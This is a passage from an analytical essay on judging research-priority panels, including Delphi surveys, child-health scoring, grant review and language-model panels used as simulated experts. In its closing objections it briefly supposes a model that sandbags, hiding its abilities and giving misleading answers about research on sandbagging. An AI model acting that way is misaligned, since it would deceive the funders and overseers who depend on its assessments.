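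The timing errors on individual topics could be large. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from body cells by 2015. In February 1997, shortly after they answered, researchers announced that they had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way. Yokoo blames the use of a median, which can hide the views of a far-sighted minority. Earlier panels were too optimistic about preventing the spread of cancer. The 1977 panel expected a practical method by 1993, the 1992 panel by 2007 or 2011, and the ninth survey's panel expected general clinical use by 2032.

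Cancer can still be a good research priority despite the repeated delays, because work on an unsolved problem can be worthwhile for decades. An easy topic can be realised on time without mattering to anyone, so the surveys' importance ratings are more relevant to funders than the predicted dates. Yokoo found that topics the experts considered unimportant were generally less likely to be realised. The experts may have recognised promising work, but government and industry may also have spent less on topics rated unimportant.

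Very large panels don't guarantee a careful procedure. In *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys*, Belton, Cuhls and Wright (2022) examined surveys with an average of about 2,000 participants. Organisers differed in how they collected panellists' reasons and passed them on between rounds. Belton and colleagues suspect that this is partly political, because organisers may need to show that many experts took part.

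### Scoring child health research, and whether anyone paid for it

In the CHNRI method, experts score research ideas instead of predicting events. Rudan and colleagues, who reviewed its first 50 uses, report that fifteen experts developed it between 2005 and 2007 in 12 meetings partly funded by the World Bank. According to *Setting global research priorities for private sector child health service delivery*, it has since become the most common way to set health research priorities, with uses that include HIV in children and child protection in humanitarian emergencies.

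*Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015* describes how funders and policymakers define the context and criteria before technical experts list and score research ideas. The standard criteria are whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment or programme would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help disadvantaged people.

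Suppose ten experts judge whether health services could deliver a new vaccine. Six say yes (1 point each), two are undecided (half a point each), one says no (0 points), and one leaves the question blank. The blank is not counted, so the score is 7 out of a possible 9, or 78 out of 100. The organisers then average the scores for all the criteria, weighting them if a wider group has supplied weights.

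Averaging can hide a fatal weakness, as in this invented comparison with equal weights.

| Criterion | Vaccine needing constant deep freezing | Training for village health workers |
|---|---|---|
| A study could answer the question | 95 | 75 |
| It would work | 90 | 75 |
| Health services could deliver it | 10 | 70 |
| It would prevent much disease | 95 | 70 |
| It would help disadvantaged people | 90 | 75 |
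| Average | 76 | 73 |

The vaccine ranks first, although nearly all the experts doubt that anyone could deliver it. Its high scores on other criteria make up for this in the average, but a village without a freezer still couldn't store it. Treating the first four scores as rough probabilities and multiplying them gives the vaccine 8% and the training 28%. The scores are shares of experts who agreed, so these figures aren't true probabilities, but a funder should still look at any idea with one very low score before accepting its rank. An AI safety funder faces the same problem with a detection method that would be valuable and effective but that no laboratory would agree to use.

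The evidence that health agencies wanted these lists is stronger than the evidence that the lists changed what the agencies funded. In 2007 and 2008, the World Health Organization commissioned five CHNRI exercises on the main causes of child deaths. In a 2016 paper on involving funders, Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues describe the aim as identifying research that could reduce deaths among children under five in poorer countries by 2015. Child deaths did fall in those years, but this is weak evidence of whether the experts chose well, because deaths were already falling before the exercises began and a project that started in 2009 had only six years to produce results and get them into clinics.

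Some funders have also used horizon scans. Wintle and colleagues report that a scan of Antarctic science led to plans for the equipment, transport and international cooperation the research would need, and that national programmes then used those plans to guide investment. The UK's Natural Environment Research Council drew on the conservation scans in its strategic planning, but it had helped pay for them, so it was already interested in the results. Researchers have used interviews to trace how some questions from the James Lind Alliance's top tens reached funders, but have not established how many would have received money anyway.

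A new European list could provide better evidence. *Research priorities for the long-term strategic research agenda for biodiversity* (Publications Office of the EU, 2026) describes how an expert panel reduced more than 8,000 research gaps, found with the help of AI, to 127 questions. Existing or planned EU-funded research substantially addressed only 27% of these questions. If someone repeats the count in 2031 and finds 50%, EU funding will have shifted towards the listed questions. To find out whether the list caused this shift, they would also have to measure how much funding had gone to a sample of the gaps that the panel left out.

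### Would another panel have chosen the same projects?

The most direct evidence on repeatability comes from grant review. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 43 reviewers assessing 25 applications, several per application. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about strengths and weaknesses, and about how serious a weakness had to be to lower the score.

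In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) found more encouraging evidence that reviewers' scores help predict a grant's results. Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those with scores one standard deviation worse had 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer related patents, even with the applicant's earlier record held constant.

The two findings can be reconciled. All of Pier and colleagues' applications had won funding, some only after revision, so the reviewers had to distinguish among good proposals. Li and Agha also studied only funded grants, but they had thousands of times as many, enough to detect a weak signal. They also used scores from whole panels, and averaging can reveal a signal that is barely detectable in any one reviewer's opinion.

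Suppose the scores of any two reviewers have a correlation *r* across a set of applications. If two separate panels of *n* people assess the same set, and each panel averages its members' scores, then the averages should have a correlation of

> n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between two reviewers | Two panels of 3 | Two panels of 10 | Two panels of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
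| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

If two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.1, the reviewers would seem to disagree about almost everything, yet two panels of 50 such reviewers would produce similar rankings. Panels of three would not, and some areas in the 2025 survey of AI safety research had only about three raters. If the correlation is zero, which is roughly what Pier and colleagues found, adding reviewers doesn't help. In that case a funder might as well set a minimum standard and draw lots among the proposals that meet it.

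Li and Agha's results are more useful to a funder than any measure of agreement, because they concern what the research produced. But publications, citations and patents are only a rough guide to the value of research. For example, a safety method might prevent a disaster but get few citations if the two laboratories that adopt it don't publicize it.

### What would the rejected research have produced?

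Li and Agha could not see what the rejected applications would have achieved with the same money. Nearly every study of research priorities lacks this comparison, and without it a panel with no skill can appear to have chosen well.

Suppose a panel picks 20 of 40 research topics at random, and a funder who trusts the panel pays for those 20. Each topic has a 60% chance of success with funding and a 20% chance without it. On average, 12 of the chosen topics will succeed, compared with 4 of the others. The panel will seem to be good at picking winners because its topics succeeded three times as often, but the funding caused the entire difference.

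A list can also be self-fulfilling even if no funder adopts it. Students choose thesis topics from it, journals invite articles on those topics, and reviewers favour proposals that cite it. If the organisers measure importance ten years later by the amount of research, they are partly measuring the effect of their own list. A 2013 scan had identified the use of gene editing against invasive species and disease-carrying insects as an issue, and such work then grew quickly, but Wintle and colleagues are careful not to suggest that the scan was the cause.

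Lists of dangers, by contrast, can look less accurate than they were. If people respond to a warning and prevent the harm, anyone who later checks the list will count that warning as a false alarm. The panels that look most accurate may then be the ones that named dangers nobody managed to prevent.

### A fair test

The organisers of a priority exercise could make most of the missing comparison possible with little extra work if they prepare for it at the start. They would need to publish the whole list, including the rejected items and their scores, and state what would count as success for each item and by what date. Years later, judges from outside the exercise would assess all the items in random order, without knowing which the panel had chosen.

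The 2026 conservation scan would be a good one to test. Its participants scored 88 issues, and 15 made the final list. In 2036, outside judges could assess whether each of the 88 had grown in importance. A single scan would reveal only a large difference between the chosen and rejected issues, though. If 11 of the 15 chosen issues (73%) and 40 of the other 73 (55%) had grown in importance, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Sutherland's group has run 17 scans, so pooling several years would give a much clearer answer, if the organisers kept records of the rejected issues.

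The funder should also compare the panel's priorities with alternatives. A simple rule might rank topics by how fast the number of papers on them is growing, and a second panel could work from the same long list. If the rule does as well as the panel, the funder can save the experts' time.

To measure the effect of publicity, which blind judging doesn't remove, the organisers could publish a random 15 of the 30 highest-scoring topics and keep the rest sealed. If the published topics later attract more money and research, the difference is probably due to publication, since the panel rated both groups highly. If the sealed topics do better than low-scoring ones, the panel probably had some skill. Organisers shouldn't seal an urgent warning, but many research topics can wait a few years without much harm.

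Finding out whether the research was worth the money also requires recording how much each topic received from all funders and comparing results per dollar. Awarding some grants at random would separate the effect of the money from the panel's skill in choosing. A funder that can't accept random awards could fund a few topics just below the cut-off and see whether they do noticeably worse than those just above it.

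## Can AI models serve as the panel?

To check one expert panel against another, an organiser has to recruit and pay a second group of experts. A panel of language models could produce a second set of judgments in minutes for a few dollars. In recent tests, such panels have come close to human panels when estimating well-defined probabilities, and AI systems now forecast near-term events about as accurately as the best humans. Models have done much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing, which is what a funder most needs to know.

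### How a model panel works

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses language models for every part of a Delphi study except choosing the question and the evidence. The panel is five instances of one model, each given a different *persona*, a short description of an expert to imitate. For cybersecurity, the personas include a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each instance gets the same evidence and gives a private estimate with reasons. Another instance summarises the estimates and main arguments without attribution, and the five then revise their answers. The final figure is usually the mean or median.

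Human Delphi studies can take months, but Lorenz and Fritz used AI models to repeat a human study of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) in 11 minutes. The repeat cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The researchers first tested the panels on figures they could check, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, described the agent, and asked the panel to estimate the figure from the other agents' results. The two models' panels were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels' estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.91 to 0.98. The panels were less good at judging their own uncertainty, since the ranges they gave contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time.

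This test had a single round without feedback, so it is evidence about the models' estimates, not the Delphi procedure. It also mostly required the models to fill a gap in a table. On one set of tasks, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Forecasts of AI progress often require this kind of extrapolation.

### Do model panels agree with human ones?

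Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies. In one, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated how much AI would help an attacker develop malware. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's panel was within 5 points of one of them.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the ransomware study. Nine experts followed the IDEA protocol to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. The model panels tracked the human medians well on probabilities, but not on open-ended quantities. The table gives median estimates for the highest level of AI ability.

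| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Average ransom, original wording (first round) | $550,000 | $750,000 | $220,000 | $575,000 |
| Average ransom, clearer wording (first round) | $550,000 | not asked | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |

These differences grow when a risk model multiplies the quantities. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year from the human figures, 8,000 from GPT-5.1's and 158,000 from Opus 4.1's.

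The ransom estimates went wrong because of an ambiguous question, and they show that model panels can herd too. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was meant to be about the second figure, but four of the five personas on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000. The fifth Opus persona started from the right figure and estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI. After seeing that the others were much lower, it cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it had been "an outlier on the high side". The others' written reasons hadn't mentioned the multiplication, so the feedback didn't reveal the mistake. The fifth GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly guessed why the others were lower.

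The third study was about sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. Under high warming, human experts' median estimate of the rise by 2050 was 120 mm, while both models' medians were about 65 mm.

Murray and colleagues ran a simulated panel alongside the human one, using five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated panel's did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Sonnet 4.5 estimated less risk than the human experts and Opus 4.1 estimated more, so an organiser could change the conclusion by choosing a different model. Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts for eight more scenarios, with no human panel for comparison, and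 they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more demanding use, in which a Delphi panel made up entirely of models could put a probability on each claim in a safety case. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Outsiders could rerun the panel and read its reasons, which they can't do with a developer's private judgement.

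However, small errors in the panel's estimates can matter a great deal in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case required 99.3% confidence in each part (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If the right figure for each part were 97%, the total would be only 81%. A biased panel would also give the same biased answer every time, and a developer could keep rewording the questions until the panel gave a high enough figure. An outside body should therefore choose the questions, evidence and models in advance.

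### Have AI forecasters caught up with the best humans?

The strongest evidence for using models comes from forecasting. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Some questions come from data series such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and similar platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

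In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells its superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they see. Dominus (2026) found that by August none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median, had clearly beaten those prices. The platform questions may therefore reveal little about the skill of humans or AI systems.

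Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoid most of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer new questions and can discuss them, while the AI systems, or bots, can't see the professionals' forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question, which roughly means they gave 22% more probability to what happened. The lead fell to 1.25 points in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament and to 0.26 points in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, but the two teams are now about equal.

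These tournaments ask about events in the next few months, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A funder needs to know what will happen in several years if it funds a project and if it doesn't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than they did on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is now testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

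AI forecasts are cheap enough for a funder to try. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that one system took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The same two systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose own movement is putting money into such a treaty, remained hopeful, arguing that the question was too unusual for the systems to handle well. That may be right, but a funder could dismiss any unwelcome forecast this way, so it should decide which kinds of questions it trusts the systems on before it sees their answers.

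### Choosing an experiment and choosing a field

Models have also become good at deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. A separate AI agent wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well the participants designed experiments and learned from the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

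Human experts were better at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment.

A researcher choosing an experiment in TasteVal gets a score within hours and can try something else if it is low. A funder choosing a field may wait years for results and can't fund every field to see which works best. The funder also has no agreed score, because the value of the results depends partly on how people weigh different harms. Jaffe and Sherburn note that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. When they withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, an older model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, but four problems are too few to rule out chance.

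*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test from Anthropic, resembled a funder's decision much more closely. AI safety researchers scored research proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and one proposal scored much higher than the other. Other researchers' scores favoured the higher-scoring proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most models did little better than chance.

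The "right" answer here is other researchers' opinion, so a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been correct. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering for confidence. The result still gives funders little reason to let models choose between proposals, though it dates from August 2026 and newer models may do better.

### Objections to simulated experts

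The most serious objection is that five copies of one model may share their mistakes. In the ransomware study, first-round answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. If the personas' errors had a correlation of 0.9, five personas would be equivalent to only 1.1 independent experts, by the formula for shared error.

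An organiser can reduce the problem by using models from several developers and reporting the spread of their first-round answers. Adding as many models as possible is a mistake. In Metaculus's summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly tied with them. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so even a mixed panel may be less varied than it seems.

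Models may also repeat published opinion. If asked to rank safety research, they may reproduce the 2025 survey of 105 areas, including its gaps. Human experts read the same papers, but some also know about failed or unpublished work. Organisers can test whether a model panel responds to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added recent measurements to the briefing on ice sheets, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. A safety funder could likewise add an unpublished result to the briefing and see whether the ratings change. This test doesn't help with areas that nobody has thought of. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new ideas in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the human experts' submissions.

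Good test results can be misleading if a model saw the answers in training. Lorenz and Fritz checked for this by asking the models to recall agents' success rates without seeing the other agents' results. The errors were about three to four times as large as the panels', so memory alone can't explain the panels' accuracy. They couldn't rule out memorization for the ice-sheet study, which came out in 2019. The safest tests use questions that nobody can answer yet, a point Epoch AI makes about ForecastBench.

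Finally, the companies that make the models have an interest in the answers. A safety panel might have to compare research that would help companies release products with research that could delay them, and training could tilt a model's answers without anyone outside the company knowing. Many human experts work for the same companies, but readers can find out who employs them and give their answers less weight. Models whose weights anyone can download are a partial check. Their makers have interests too, but an outside group can keep a fixed copy and rerun the panel. Two of these models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, matched the leading models on the cybersecurity estimates. Asking models to assess research on sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, raises a further problem, because a model that does this might also give misleading answers about how much the research matters.

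### Helping the experts instead

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human experts, and their calibration as an unsolved problem. For setting research priorities, the case for supplementing human experts is much stronger than the case for replacing them, because people can then check a model's work before it affects the ranking.

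Models are useful for testing a questionnaire before any expert sees it. The confusion over ransoms would have been easy to fix at that stage. An organiser could run the draft through several models, look for answers that fall into separate clusters, and check whether the reasons given rest on different interpretations of the question. Organisers can also use models to draft precise forecasting questions and search for earlier studies, much as psychologists used them to help design experiments in an adversarial collaboration.

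AI models are also promising for summarising panellists' reasons, which human organisers often neglect to do. If 50 experts each comment on 20 research areas, somebody has to read 1,000 comments between rounds. A model can group them in minutes, but a summary that leaves out one person's objection could do real damage. The organiser should also give panellists the original comments and ask anyone with an unusual view whether the summary is fair.

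A model panel can also rate the areas separately, after the human experts have given their private first answers. Where the two panels differ widely, the organiser can look for a missed fact or an ambiguous question. The organiser shouldn't add the models' ratings to the human average, because a thousand model instances cost little and could outweigh the experts' ratings. Models can show how a ranking changes under different weights for deaths and economic losses, but people should choose the weights.
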